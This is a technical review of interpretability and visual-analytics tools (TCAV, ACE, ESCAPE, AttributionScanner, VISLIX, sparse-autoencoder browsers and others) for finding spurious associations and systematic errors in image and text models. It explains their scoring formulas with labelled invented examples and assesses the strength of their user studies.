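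*DASH* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2022) lets users find a feature that misleads a classifier, generate images that break the link between that feature and the label, and retrain the model. Ten people, nearly all graduate students, tested it on two classifiers with accuracies below 55%. One had learned to rely on the colour of fruit and the other on whether cartoon characters wore sunglasses. All ten raised the cartoon classifier's accuracy to 90%, and seven raised the fruit classifier's to 65%.

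These results don't show that DASH works better than other methods. Nobody attempted the task without it, the participants knew there was a bias to find, and Kwon and colleagues concede that the datasets were small and the biases simple. But the tool does support both of the supposedly missing activities. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge this in their own review of related work, writing that users of DASH can identify biases from irrelevant concepts and that its designers proposed a way to mitigate them.

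ConceptExtract is a partial counterexample from a team that included Panpan Xu, who also worked on ESCAPE. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it in *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* on a model that detects lost cargo on roads. In one example, a user notices that the model sometimes misses an object lying in the shadow of a tree. She trains a small network to find other shadows and confirms that the model does worse on those images. The researchers then added artificial shadows to the training data. The overlap between the predicted and actual areas of cargo, as a share of their combined area, rose from 50.6% to 53.1% in one model and from 57.4% to 58.6% in another.

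The road example shows how a systematic error was inspected and modestly repaired. It is less clear that the error came from a spurious association, because the model may simply have seen too few objects in shadow. Zhao and colleagues found a likely spurious association in another model but did not try to remove it. That model relied heavily on human faces to recognise the tench, a fish that people often hold up in photographs. Zhao and colleagues wrote both scenarios themselves, and an industry expert gave feedback on a walk-through of the road example. The demonstrations therefore show what the tool supports, but not what an independent analyst would find with it.

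The claim is also too broad for the field beyond these four works. According to Ahn and colleagues, three other interactive tools, Deblinder, SEAL and Error Analysis, were proposed to mitigate systematic errors, for example by labelling subclasses or collecting reports from users.

The ESCAPE paper later makes a more limited claim, that the tool differs from ConceptExtract and ConceptExplainer because it highlights and validates spurious associations between concepts and misclassifications. This is still slightly too strong, because ConceptExtract can display a confusion matrix for the images that contain a chosen concept, which already connects the concept with the errors.

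ESCAPE shows how much a concept influences each prediction alongside whether the concept is tied more closely to one class than to another in the training data, and it lets the user try to weaken that tie. Users of DASH had to judge by eye, from maps, galleries and attribution maps, whether a feature was misleading the model. ConceptExtract scores a concept's influence on each prediction but doesn't measure its tie to a class in the training data, and its designers made their repairs outside the tool.

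## Tools for exploring the concepts a model has learned

ACE, ConceptExtract and ConceptExplainer all use testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) to score how much a concept influences an image classifier. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) designed TCAV in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* so that people could ask about a model in their own terms rather than in pixels. An analyst can define a concept such as "striped" or "grassy" by collecting examples of it, even though the classifier's training images usually don't have such labels.

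### How TCAV scores a concept

Suppose the analyst from the invented session wants to know whether her classifier uses grass to recognise dogs. She runs photographs of grass and random photographs through the model, and records the embedding that represents each one at a layer she chooses. She then trains a linear classifier to find the flat boundary that best separates the grass embeddings from the random ones. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to that boundary and points towards the grass side.

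Next she takes the photographs labelled "dog" and calculates, for each one, whether a small move in the grass direction would raise the model's score for "dog". For a photograph *x*, a class *k* and a concept *C*, this sensitivity is

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v_C$$

where *f*(*x*) is the embedding, *hₖ* is the class score that the rest of the model computes from it, and *v*_C is the concept vector, scaled to length one. The gradient ∇*hₖ* lists how fast the score changes with each number in the embedding. The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs for which the sensitivity is positive:

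$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

where *Xₖ* is the set of inputs labelled *k*.

For an invented example, let the embeddings have only two numbers and let the grass direction be (0.6, 0.8). The analyst tests five photographs of dogs:

| Invented example | Gradient of the dog score | Sensitivity to grass |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| Photograph B | (3, 0) | 1.8 |
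| Photograph C | (−1, 2) | 1.0 |
| Photograph D | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 |
| Photograph E | (0.5, −1) | −0.5 |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. Moving the embedding of photograph A by 0.1 in the grass direction would raise its dog score by about 0.2. Photograph D counts as much as A towards the TCAV score, although its sensitivity is a tenth as large. A TCAV score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that grass accounts for 80% of the decision.

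Any two sets of photographs will produce a direction, even if the photographs in each set have nothing in common. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random photographs each time. A meaningless direction should give scores that average about 0.5, so they discard a concept unless a statistical test shows that its average differs from that. In one layer of a standard network, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed this test.

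A direction can pass the test without meaning what the analyst thinks it means. Photographs of lawns usually show daylight too, so a "grass" direction may partly represent daylight and would pass just as easily. One way to check is to sort other images by how well they match the direction. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" direction, the top three were pinstripes, which suggests the direction had picked up business clothing.

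The TCAV paper also describes a test in which the researchers knew roughly what the answer should be. They added captions to photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. They then measured each network's accuracy on photographs without captions to find out how much it relied on the picture. All four networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, and the TCAV scores agreed. For cucumbers, the networks trained on less reliable captions relied more on the picture, and their TCAV scores for the picture were higher.

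This experiment tested the calculation, not whether people understand a model better after seeing the scores. Kim and colleagues recruited 50 people, but showed them attribution maps of two of the networks. Using the maps, people correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. This is a reason for caution about attribution maps, but it doesn't show how well people would have read TCAV scores, which researchers only later tested on users.

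### From chosen concepts to discovered ones

TCAV can only test concepts that an analyst thinks of and collects example images for. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, an algorithm that finds candidate concepts automatically. ACE takes about 50 images of a class and divides each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. It resizes each segment to fit the network's input, computes its embedding, groups segments with similar embeddings and drops the outliers. Each remaining group is a candidate concept, and ACE computes its TCAV score.

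In a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the most important concept for the class "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 of the training images and found a jersey in 48. To check that the high-scoring concepts mattered to the network, they removed the five most important ones from images it had classified correctly. The network then misclassified more than 80% of those images.

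Thirty people then took part in two tests of the concepts ACE had found. In the first, they picked out the one segment in six that didn't belong, and were right 99% of the time with ACE's groups and 97% of the time with groups that humans had labelled. In the second, they distinguished four segments of one concept from four random segments of the same class 95.6% of the time. They agreed less about what the concepts were. When asked for a one-word description, an average of 56% gave the most common word or a synonym. These good results show only that people can recognise the groups. Nobody was asked to predict what the network would do with an image, so the tests didn't measure whether people understood the network.

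Automatic grouping can still produce concepts that make no sense to people. ConceptExtract, by Zhao and colleagues, therefore lets the user define each concept. The user marks four or five image patches that contain, say, orange and black stripes, and the same number that don't. A small network learns from these in about 50 seconds and scores all the other patches. The user then corrects its most confident mistakes and retrains it.

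The small network takes the inspected model's embeddings as input, so it can only learn distinctions that those embeddings contain. When Zhao and colleagues searched for ride-on toy cars, only about 40% of the top 50 patches were correct using embeddings from their road-scene model, compared with about 70% using embeddings from a general image classifier. A search may fail because the model barely represents the concept, which is useful to know. These experiments measured how accurately the tool retrieves a concept. The expert's walk-through did not test understanding or ease of use.

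ACE also produces more concepts than most people would want to read through. For *ConceptExplainer*, Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) obtained 1,211 concepts from 143 ImageNet classes and built an interface for people with no expertise in deep learning. One panel shows the concepts as a grid of hexagons, grouped by similarity. Other views include a confusion matrix and a heat map of how strongly each concept affected each image in a class, with a cross above the images the model got wrong. The tool therefore does more with errors than Ahn and colleagues suggested.

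Huang and colleagues tested it on ten people, nine of them graduate students in computer science. In sessions averaging 86 minutes, the participants thought aloud as they described the concepts for particular classes, judged which ones made sense and looked for concepts that similar classes shared. Huang and colleagues report mostly favourable usability ratings and some comments, but no scores for whether the answers were correct, so the study is mainly evidence about ease of use. Three participants noticed images that seemed to contradict the explanation. One asked why the model had misclassified images of tiger cats even though the concepts strongly favoured the right class. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that users can't answer such questions with the interface.

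DASH makes its corrective images with a generative adversarial network, a model trained to produce realistic pictures. Its user test measured the accuracy of the retrained classifiers, not how well people understood them.

### Sparse autoencoders

These four tools date from 2019 to 2022 and work on image models. Newer tools often look for concepts in language models, where a single neuron may respond to several unrelated subjects and is therefore hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that re-expresses the model's embeddings as a combination of features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. It has two steps:

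$$z = f(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Here *x* is the embedding of one token (a word or part of a word) at some layer of the language model. The list *z* is much longer than *x* and holds one number per feature. The function *f* typically sets negative values to zero, and *x̂* is an approximation of *x* rebuilt from the features. Training adjusts the weights *W* and *b* to bring *x̂* as close to *x* as possible, while a constraint keeps nearly all of *z* at zero. The SAE therefore describes each token with only a few features, which encourages each feature to specialise.

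Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to a model that sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. The model represents each token by 768 numbers. The SAE has 6,144 features, only eight of which can be active for any token.

With TCAV, the analyst starts from a concept and obtains a direction. An SAE needs no examples of concepts and produces thousands of directions, one for each feature, but someone has to work out what each one means. Analysts usually do this by running a large amount of text through the model, collecting the passages that activate a feature most strongly, and asking a language model to describe what those passages have in common.

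Such a description may cover only part of what the feature responds to. One feature in the news classifier was most active on text about nuclear weapons but also responded weakly to international conflict in general. Another was most active on text about the Space Shuttle but also responded weakly to the word "shuttled" in a story unrelated to space.

### Browsing the features of a language model

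Three recent tools help people explore features in bulk, and all three depend on automatically written descriptions of those features. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptViz*, and Yan and colleagues both used Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, used an even smaller model, SmolLM2.

| Tool | Scale | How the user finds features for a concept | What the user can check |
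|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptViz | 16,384 features in each of 26 layers | Types a query, which the tool compares with the descriptions | Passages that activate the feature, its response to new text, and its effect on the model's output |
| SAE Semantic Explorer (Yan and colleagues) | About 65,000 features in each of 26 layers | Loads a list of concepts, which the tool compares with the descriptions | Neighbouring features and a linked page of details |
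| Concept Explorer (Marcílio-Jr and Eler) | 36,864 features from one layer | Browses a map of the descriptions | The passages that activate the feature most |

ConceptViz has six views, which follow the order of the work. The user enters a concept, and GPT-4o suggests a clearer wording. A second view ranks the model's layers by how many closely matching features each one contains. The user picks a layer, sees its features on a UMAP map, and opens one to read the passages that activate it. The last two views are for testing the feature. In one, the user types new text and sees which words activate it. In the other, the user steers the model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to its embeddings while it writes:

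$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

where *d* is the feature's direction and α sets how strongly to push, with negative values suppressing the feature.

In one demonstration, a user searched for "plant" and found a feature described as "references to plants and plant-related topics". One of the passages that strongly activated it was about a factory, so the user concluded that the feature responds mainly to the word "plant", though it also has botanical associations. To test this, the user had the model continue a sentence about a beautiful garden. Strengthening the feature produced more text about plants, and suppressing it shifted the text towards the surroundings and the narrator's feelings. The extra checks were worthwhile because the description matched the query but did not cover the factory passage.

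Yan and colleagues' tool starts from prepared lists of concepts, one of which has 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories, such as food and mammals. One view counts the matching features in each layer, and another shows how much the categories overlap. The tool plots the features with UMAP, which can separate close neighbours, so it also draws a graph that is less prone to this. It covers the features with overlapping balls in the original space, draws each ball as a node, and links two nodes if their balls share a feature. In both the plot and the graph, the features for food and electronic devices were mixed in an early layer and more clearly separated in a late one.

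The tool counts a feature as a match if the cosine similarity between its description and the concept's name is above a threshold, 0.5 by default. Matching on wording can pick out the wrong concept when a word has several meanings. For example, a search for "fox" retrieved features about Fox News in layer after layer. Yan and colleagues present this result as an example of a stable neighbourhood, since "wolf" was always nearby. They acknowledge that the results depend heavily on the quality of the descriptions.

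Concept Explorer is meant for people who don't have a particular concept in mind. It opens with a map of relatively few landmark features, and the user selects a region to see more of the features around it. A side panel shows each feature's description and the passages it is based on. The user can also find rare features in small, isolated regions, such as one that responds to dashes and list markers.

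The positions on this map come from the descriptions, as they do in ConceptViz. Two features may therefore sit side by side because GPT-5 mini described them in similar words, even if SmolLM2 uses them differently. Marcílio-Jr and Eler marked the activating word with double angle brackets in the passages they gave to GPT-5 mini. Several of the descriptions mention words in double angle brackets, and the demonstration lists such brackets among the concepts found in SmolLM2. These mentions of brackets are probably an artefact of the labelling prompt. A user could check this by giving SmolLM2 text with and without the brackets, but Concept Explorer has no view for testing new text.

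Yan and colleagues, like Marcílio-Jr and Eler, explored the features themselves and reported what they found, but didn't test their tools on users. Li and colleagues tested ConceptViz with 12 computer-science students who already had some knowledge of SAEs. The students had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to explore a concept of their choice. They then rated the tool on ten questions, with averages between 4.33 and 4.67 out of 5. These ratings show that the students liked ConceptViz, but not whether it gave them an accurate picture of the model. Li and colleagues don't report how many students found a suitable feature, and nobody attempted the task with another tool.

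Researchers can test understanding more directly. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), 42 people looked for the odd one out among four examples of a concept and rated how clear the concepts were. Another 24 were tested on forward simulatability, or how well a person can predict a model's output when given an explanation. The second test is closer to a test of understanding, because people can recognise a concept without knowing what the model does with it.

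### What a concept can reveal about errors

A high TCAV score for grass and dogs means that, for most photographs of dogs, a little more grass would raise the model's dog score. The model might still classify every cat on a lawn correctly. To explain why it mistakes any cats on lawns for dogs, the analyst would need to know how grass affects the dog score in photographs of cats, but the TCAV score covers only images labelled "dog".

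The same gap appears when Kim and colleagues apply TCAV to a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 and often graded mild cases (level 1) as moderate (level 2). At level 1, the model was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with more severe disease. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight. The aneurysms could explain the errors, but a high TCAV score at level 1 means, by definition, that they raise an image's score for level 1. Explaining why the model chose level 2 would require comparing this with their effect on the score for level 2.

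Sometimes a concept reveals a fault in the data rather than in the model. One participant in Huang and colleagues' study wondered why tiger stripes appeared among the concepts for "tiger cat", a much smaller animal. The participant then noticed that some images with that label showed real tigers, so the model's apparent errors on those images were due to wrong labels.

Comparing models by concept can also show that they fail on different images. Zhao and colleagues found that one network did better than another on images containing human faces but worse on those containing sky. They averaged the two networks' predictions, which raised accuracy on ten difficult classes to 81.8%, from 80.0% and 80.5% for each network alone. Averaging often helps even when nobody has looked at the concepts, so this small gain is weak evidence that the comparison was useful.

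Kerrigan and colleagues designed SAEfarer to start from a model's errors. The tool builds a separate confusion matrix for each SAE feature, using only the articles that activate it. The analyst chooses a kind of error, such as Sci/Tech articles that the model labels Business, and the tool ranks the features by how common that error is among the articles that activate each one. The analyst can then open a feature to read short passages that activate it, try it on new text, and see how the predicted probabilities change as the feature becomes more active.

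The multiple comparisons problem affects this ranking too. Suppose the model gets 10% of articles wrong, and each of the 6,144 features activates on 20 articles at random. About 265 features would then have an error rate of 25% or more by chance. SAEfarer shows how often each feature activates, so an analyst can set aside the rarest ones, but she would still need new articles to confirm a pattern.

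Five PhD students who study interpretability each tried SAEfarer on the news classifier for 30 minutes. They gave it an average of 79 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, which counts as "good". Kerrigan and colleagues interviewed them about the tool's strengths and weaknesses but didn't score their conclusions about the model, so this too was a test of usability. In the interviews, some participants described features with high error rates where the model's confusion seemed reasonable. They couldn't tell whether the model or the label was wrong, because the tool showed only a few words around each activating token and not the whole article.

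Even a pattern that holds up on new articles may not explain the errors. Kerrigan and colleagues point out that their rankings show correlation, not cause. For example, articles about a software company's share price might activate a finance feature and also confuse the model for some other reason. One possible test is to steer the model by suppressing the feature, then run the misclassified articles again and count how many are classified correctly. SAEfarer doesn't include steering, and Yan and colleagues cite evidence that SAE features can be unstable and that SAEs may do worse than simpler methods at steering a model.

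## Tools built to find systematic errors and spurious associations

ESCAPE, AttributionScanner and VISLIX start with images that the model gets wrong, or gets right for a bad reason, and help the analyst find what those images have in common. Most concept tools instead start with a feature, such as grass, and measure its effect on the model. The three tools divide the work between analyst and software differently. In ESCAPE, the analyst spots the feature and the software measures it. AttributionScanner groups images by the features that influenced the predictions. VISLIX groups the failures and also suggests an explanation in words.

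### How an analyst works in ESCAPE

Ahn and colleagues divide the work into four tasks: diagnosing where the errors are, identifying a feature that might explain them, validating the explanation, and mitigating the problem.

Diagnosis starts with a confusion matrix. Each error cell has a pink circle showing the number of mistakes and, inside it, a dark red circle showing the number of unknown-unknowns, which are errors made with high confidence. A developer can send low-confidence predictions to a person for checking, but that doesn't catch unknown-unknowns. The analyst then picks two classes, such as cats and dogs, and every other view covers only that pair.

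To identify a feature in ESCAPE, the user explores a UMAP map of the test images, where errors appear as larger, filled dots. A slider hides everything except the most confident errors. When she selects a patch of the map, its images appear in four panes: correctly classified cats, cats misclassified as dogs, dogs misclassified as cats, and correctly classified dogs. ESCAPE thus shows correctly classified images alongside the errors automatically, whereas the analyst in the invented session with the lawns had to open the correctly classified cats herself to learn that few of them were on grass.

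Once the user notices a recurring feature, the software cuts the images into segments and plots the segments too. When the user clicks a segment of lawn, the software selects the ten segments most like it. The user then deletes any that don't belong and names the group "grass".

The validation view is a scatterplot of concepts. A concept's horizontal position shows whether it is more closely associated with one class than the other in the training data, and its vertical position shows how strongly it influences the misclassifications. A concept far out on both axes is likely a spurious association.

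The vertical position comes from a variant of TCAV. ESCAPE calculates the sensitivities on only the misclassified images, not all the images of a class, which is much closer to what the analyst wants to know. It also uses the average of the segments as the concept's direction and omits the repeated runs that TCAV uses to screen out meaningless directions.

To reduce a spurious association, ESCAPE subtracts the concept's direction from the embeddings of the training images most associated with that concept. A chart shows how much of the imbalance between the classes remains as the analyst includes more images. The line on this chart can fall without the model making fewer errors, so the analyst needs to measure errors separately.

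### How ESCAPE scores an association

The horizontal position takes several steps to calculate. ESCAPE first measures how closely an image *x* matches a concept *c* by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

$$\cos(v_x, v_c) = \frac{v_x \cdot v_c}{\lVert v_x \rVert \, \lVert v_c \rVert}$$

This works badly on raw embeddings. If all the embeddings lie far from zero in roughly the same direction, every image seems to match every concept. ESCAPE therefore subtracts the average image embedding from the image and segment embeddings, then divides by the standard deviation of the image embeddings. The invented numbers below assume two-dimensional embeddings, an average image embedding of (10, 10) and a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension.

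| Invented example | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | (12, 11) | (2, 1) |
| Grass | (11.5, 10) | (1.5, 0) |
| Cage | (9, 11) | (−1, 1) |
| Similarity of photograph to grass | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Similarity of photograph to cage | 0.99 | −0.32 |

A cluttered photograph may still match several concepts. ESCAPE compares the concepts within each image, finds the one that stands out most, and uses this to rank images by how exclusively they match a concept. It then combines the exclusivity rank with the rank by raw similarity:

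$$A = \left( \frac{w}{r_{\text{excl}}} + \frac{1-w}{r_{\text{raw}}} \right)^{-1}$$

Both ranks run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the strongest match. Ahn and colleagues set the weight *w* to 0.2. An image with an exclusivity rank of 0.9 and a raw rank of 0.5 scores 1/(0.2/0.9 + 0.8/0.5), or about 0.55. If the two ranks are swapped, the score rises to 0.78, because raw similarity has four times the weight of exclusivity. When Ahn and colleagues used the scores to retrieve misclassified images that contained a given concept, the combined score generally did better than raw similarity alone.

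A drawback is that an image's score for grass therefore depends on which other concepts the analyst has defined. If she adds "fence", some photographs that stood out for grass may now stand out for fences, and their grass scores change even though the model and the photographs are the same.

Finally, ESCAPE adds up the scores in each class and subtracts:

$$D_c = \sum_{x \in \text{dogs}} A_{c,x} - \sum_{x \in \text{cats}} A_{c,x}$$

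A positive result means that the concept is more strongly associated with dogs than with cats. Because the scores are summed and not averaged, the result also depends on the size of each class. If 300 dog photographs and 100 cat photographs all score 0.5 for grass, the difference is 150 − 50 = 100, and grass seems strongly associated with dogs even though the dog photographs are no grassier than the cat photographs. An analyst with classes of unequal size should divide each sum by the number of images in that class.

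### Following grass and cages through the tool

Ahn and colleagues demonstrated ESCAPE on a classifier trained on deliberately skewed data. They started with 2,600 photographs of cats and dogs and removed some from the training set so that grass, people, and jeans or sky-blue objects appeared more often with dogs, while cages and red or pink objects appeared more often with cats. Two experts in predictive modelling, from statistics and chemical engineering, then tried the tool.

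One expert filtered the map to show only cats that the model had confidently classified as dogs. Hovering over two regions, he found cats with people in one and cats on grass in the other. When he added the correct predictions back, the grass images formed a separate region in which the model had classified every image as a dog, including a few cats. He suspected that the model associated grass with dogs, and the validation view supported this. Grass was associated more with dogs than with cats in the training data, and it influenced the errors on cats. He chose to remove its influence and selected 200 of the 413 candidate images because the curve flattened at that number.

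The other expert noticed a group of misclassified dogs in cages and guessed that the model linked cages with cats. In the validation view, however, "cage" had a similar influence on the errors in both directions, and the images that matched it best contained tiles, leashes, walls and rugs as well as cages. All of these had a pattern of stripes or a grid, and the leashes appeared mainly with dogs. The model had apparently learned something broader than cages, and an analyst who looked only at the gallery would have settled on the wrong concept.

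The experts had some help, as the validation plot also included concepts that the software had detected automatically and four that the researcher had added. The session shows that an expert can trace a planted fault from the map to the score, but it is weaker evidence that an expert would find an unknown fault alone.

A second demonstration follows a fictional data scientist as she inspects a model with 20 classes. The model misclassified some birds as aeroplanes. These birds were photographed in front of fences, cages or shelters, whose straight lines resembled a runway. Red and blue stripes were associated more with aeroplanes than with birds, but more with trains than with aeroplanes. ESCAPE therefore measures a concept's association with a class only relative to one other class. Twenty classes make 190 pairs, so the analyst relies on the confusion matrix to choose which pairs to inspect.

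Ahn and colleagues also report that the software slows down when it displays more than about 15,000 items. Some users wanted to test combinations of concepts, such as black fur without a person in the picture, which a score for single concepts doesn't capture.

### How AttributionScanner groups images

ESCAPE is less useful for finding a spurious association that causes no visible errors, because the analyst starts from the misclassified images. *AttributionScanner* (Xuan, Ono and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that also covers correct predictions. It works on convolutional image classifiers and groups images by which parts influenced the prediction.

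A convolutional network represents an image as a grid, with a list of features *F*ᵢⱼ at each position. A method called Grad-CAM gives each position a weight *W*ᵢⱼ for its influence on the prediction, and AttributionScanner uses these weights to average the features:

$$F_W = \sum_{i,j} W_{ij} F_{ij}, \qquad \sum_{i,j} W_{ij} = 1$$

Suppose a portrait has only two positions, hair with features (4, 0) and mouth with features (0, 5). A plain average gives (2, 2.5). If the mouth has 80% of the influence, the weighted average is (0.8, 4). This places the portrait near others for which the model relied on the mouth, regardless of hair colour.

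The tool makes a flat UMAP map of these averages and divides it into slices with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of a chosen number of centres. It increases the number of slices until the images in each one are similar enough, which in the demonstrations meant an average cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the slice's centre. Because the slices come from the flat map, where distances can be misleading, this check can reveal slices that mix unlike images, though it can't detect a natural group that the map has split in two.

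The software shows each slice as a tile in a mosaic. It starts from the average of the slice's images and adjusts the pixels until the network's features match the slice's weighted average. This produces a synthetic picture of what the slice's images share, as the network represents it. The tile for a slice where the model relied on grey hair might show grey strands. Making 50 tiles took under three minutes on one graphics card. The analyst can also sort the slices by accuracy in a table and open any slice to see its photographs with their attribution maps.

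When she decides that a slice relies on a legitimate feature or a spurious one, she labels it "core" or "spurious". The software then estimates how likely every other slice is to be spurious. It links each image to the others, with stronger links between images that are closer on the map, and repeats this update until the scores settle:

$$Y^{(t+1)} = \alpha T Y^{(t)} + (1-\alpha) Y$$

*Y* contains the analyst's labels, and *T* contains the link strengths, scaled so that each image's links add up to 1. In each round, an image's score moves towards the average of its neighbours' scores, while the second term pulls the scores of labelled images back towards the analyst's labels. α sets how much weight the neighbours get.

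Spreading labels saves a lot of clicking, but it assumes that spurious slices are close together and far from the core ones. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails when there are many classes. Huskies and king penguins, for example, may be far apart on the map even though the model recognises both by legitimate features. The links also depend on positions on a UMAP map, so a label is more reliable when it spreads to nearby slices than to distant ones. The analyst can overrule any score.

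### Mouths, backgrounds and waterbirds

Xuan and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise grey hair in CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces. The classifier was 98.03% accurate. Experts used AttributionScanner to look for hidden faults in it.

Two tiles on the left of the mosaic showed patterns of grey hair. The attribution maps were consistent with this, so the experts labelled these slices "core". After the software spread the labels, many slices on the right received high scores for spuriousness. The experts eventually marked five slices as spurious, including ones where the model relied on the background, the mouth or the eyes. The background slice had an accuracy of only 72.41%. Its tile was an unrecognisable jumble of colours, so the experts had to consult the attribution maps. They also found wrong labels, including people marked as grey-haired who weren't.

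Some of the biased slices had high accuracy, so an analyst who looked only at errors would probably have missed them. This is the best argument for grouping images by attribution. But the attribution maps don't show why the mouth and eyes mattered. The model may have used wrinkles around them as a sign of age. If so, adding photographs of young people with grey hair would help, whereas cropping out mouths might just make the model rely on foreheads instead.

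The second demonstration used Waterbirds, a standard test for spurious associations. Its images combine birds cut out of photographs with new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. Xuan and colleagues' classifier was 85.74% accurate.

The experts sorted the slices by accuracy and immediately found one where the model relied on water, which they labelled spurious. Another low-accuracy slice, some distance away on the map, also received a high score. In that slice, the model relied on land backgrounds and misclassified many waterbirds as landbirds. Its birds looked very different but had similar backgrounds, whereas the birds looked very much alike in a slice where the model relied on them. The experts concluded that the model uses whichever feature is more consistent. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it.

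The experts also knew about the bias before they started. Xuan and colleagues disclose this and explain that the experts proceeded as if they didn't know, but someone who expects the background to matter will still recognise a watery tile at once. The demonstration therefore shows that AttributionScanner displays the bias clearly, but not that people would discover it without knowing about it beforehand.

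Ten machine-learning experts who were not authors of the paper gave feedback on the tool. Eight strongly agreed that it helps with validating models, and all said they were very confident in what they had found. Two were neutral or somewhat doubtful about whether they could understand a slice from its synthetic picture alone. Nobody checked whether the experts' conclusions were correct, and the earlier test of attribution maps on captioned photographs showed that confidence is a poor substitute for such a check.

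### How VISLIX explains failures in words

ESCAPE and AttributionScanner are built for classifiers, which assign one label to each image. An object detector draws a box around every car or person it finds, so it can be right about one car and wrong about another in the same photograph. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for object detectors.

A detection usually counts as correct if the area its box shares with the true box is more than half of the two boxes' combined area. A false positive is a box with no matching object, and a false negative is an object the detector missed. For each, VISLIX crops the box and a surrounding region twice its size, passes both crops through a general-purpose image model, BLIP-2, and joins the two embeddings. In one example, a car detector put a box around three barrels. The wider crop shows the barrels are in a motorcycle's sidecar,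 which makes the mistake easier to understand.

The software then reduces the embeddings to ten dimensions with UMAP and clusters them with HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions and labels isolated points as noise. Each dense region of failures becomes a slice. The failures in a slice have similar BLIP-2 embeddings, but the detector may have failed on them for different reasons.

Two language models write the explanations. LLaVA, which accepts images, answers fixed questions about each failure, such as what the box contains, how good the light is and whether something blocks the view. GPT-3.5 takes these answers, generates up to ten more questions and writes a short account of the likely cause. It then summarises the most typical accounts in each slice. GPT-3.5 works only from LLaVA's descriptions, and neither model tests a cause by running the detector on an altered image, so the explanations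 are educated guesses. Preparing them took more than 14 hours for a person detector with 2,874 failures.

The analyst sees a list of slices, a density map of the failures, and the details of any slice she opens. She can edit an explanation that seems wrong. She can also create slices by brushing over an area of the map or typing a description such as "car in the snow".

### The six-expert study

Six engineers and researchers who work on driver assistance and automated driving tested VISLIX, which none of them had seen before. Three explored detectors for cars and people, and the other three explored those for dogs and chairs. Each had a ten-minute tutorial and thirty minutes with the tool.

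They quickly found plausible weaknesses. The car detector confused cars with buses, motorcycles and vehicles at airports, and performed poorly on display cars with open bonnets. The dog detector mistook sheep and cows for dogs. The chair detector missed chairs with people sitting on them and chairs of unusual design. Some apparent failures were faults in the data. One expert said of a car slice, "The model is identifying a car, but the labeler did not."

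One expert also found a slice that the software had missed. He noticed a dense patch on the person detector's map, brushed over it, and found many images of people with horses. The slice had a precision of only 0.32, meaning that about a third of the detector's boxes there were correct.

Another expert wondered whether snow was a problem for the car detector. A text search returned 5 false positives and 8 false negatives, and VISLIX reported a precision of 0.38 and a recall (the share of real cars detected) of 0.27. Those figures imply only three correct detections. The same detector had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.78 over all the images, so it seems to perform much worse in snow.

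The comparison is unfair, though, because the search returns only failures, and VISLIX adds a correct detection only if its embedding lies very close to one of them. A car that stands out clearly against the snow may look too different from the failures to be included. To learn whether snow matters, the expert would have to calculate recall on all the cars in snow, including the easy ones. The same caution applies to every slice in VISLIX, since they all start from failures.

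The experts also judged the written explanations for the two detectors that they had not explored. They agreed with 65%, were neutral about 21% and disagreed with 14%. Yan and colleagues examined the explanations with the worst ratings. According to one, the dog detector had mistaken towels, pillows and furniture for parts of a dog. The detector had more likely found only part of each dog because towels and pillows hid the rest. Most of the accounts of individual failures were sound, but GPT-3.5 introduced the error when it combined them. Another explanation attributed false detections of chairs to "fabric, spheres, reflective surfaces, or wigs", when the actual cause was that the boxes were tiny. Yan and colleagues gave the language model the size of the box, but it often failed to use the information.

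An expert could spot these mistakes from a sample of the images. The ratings can't reveal explanations that are plausible but wrong, which are more dangerous. Two of the six also found the explanations superficial.

### What VLSlice and VibE add

Two other tools show how to check a first impression. Slyman, Kahng and Lee (2023), in *VLSlice*, studied CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. CLIP has no fixed classes, so there is no confusion matrix to start from. The analyst instead enters two captions, such as "a photo of a person" and "a photo of a CEO". The tool takes the images that best fit the plain caption, typically 3,000, and calculates how far each one moves up or down the ranking when the caption changes:

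$$\Delta C = P_{\text{CEO}} - P_{\text{person}}$$

Each *P* is the share of images that score no higher than the given image. A photograph at the 40th percentile for "person" and the 90th for "CEO" has a ΔC of 0.5. Subtracting the plain caption's rank helps because a clear, typical picture of a person may score well on both captions.

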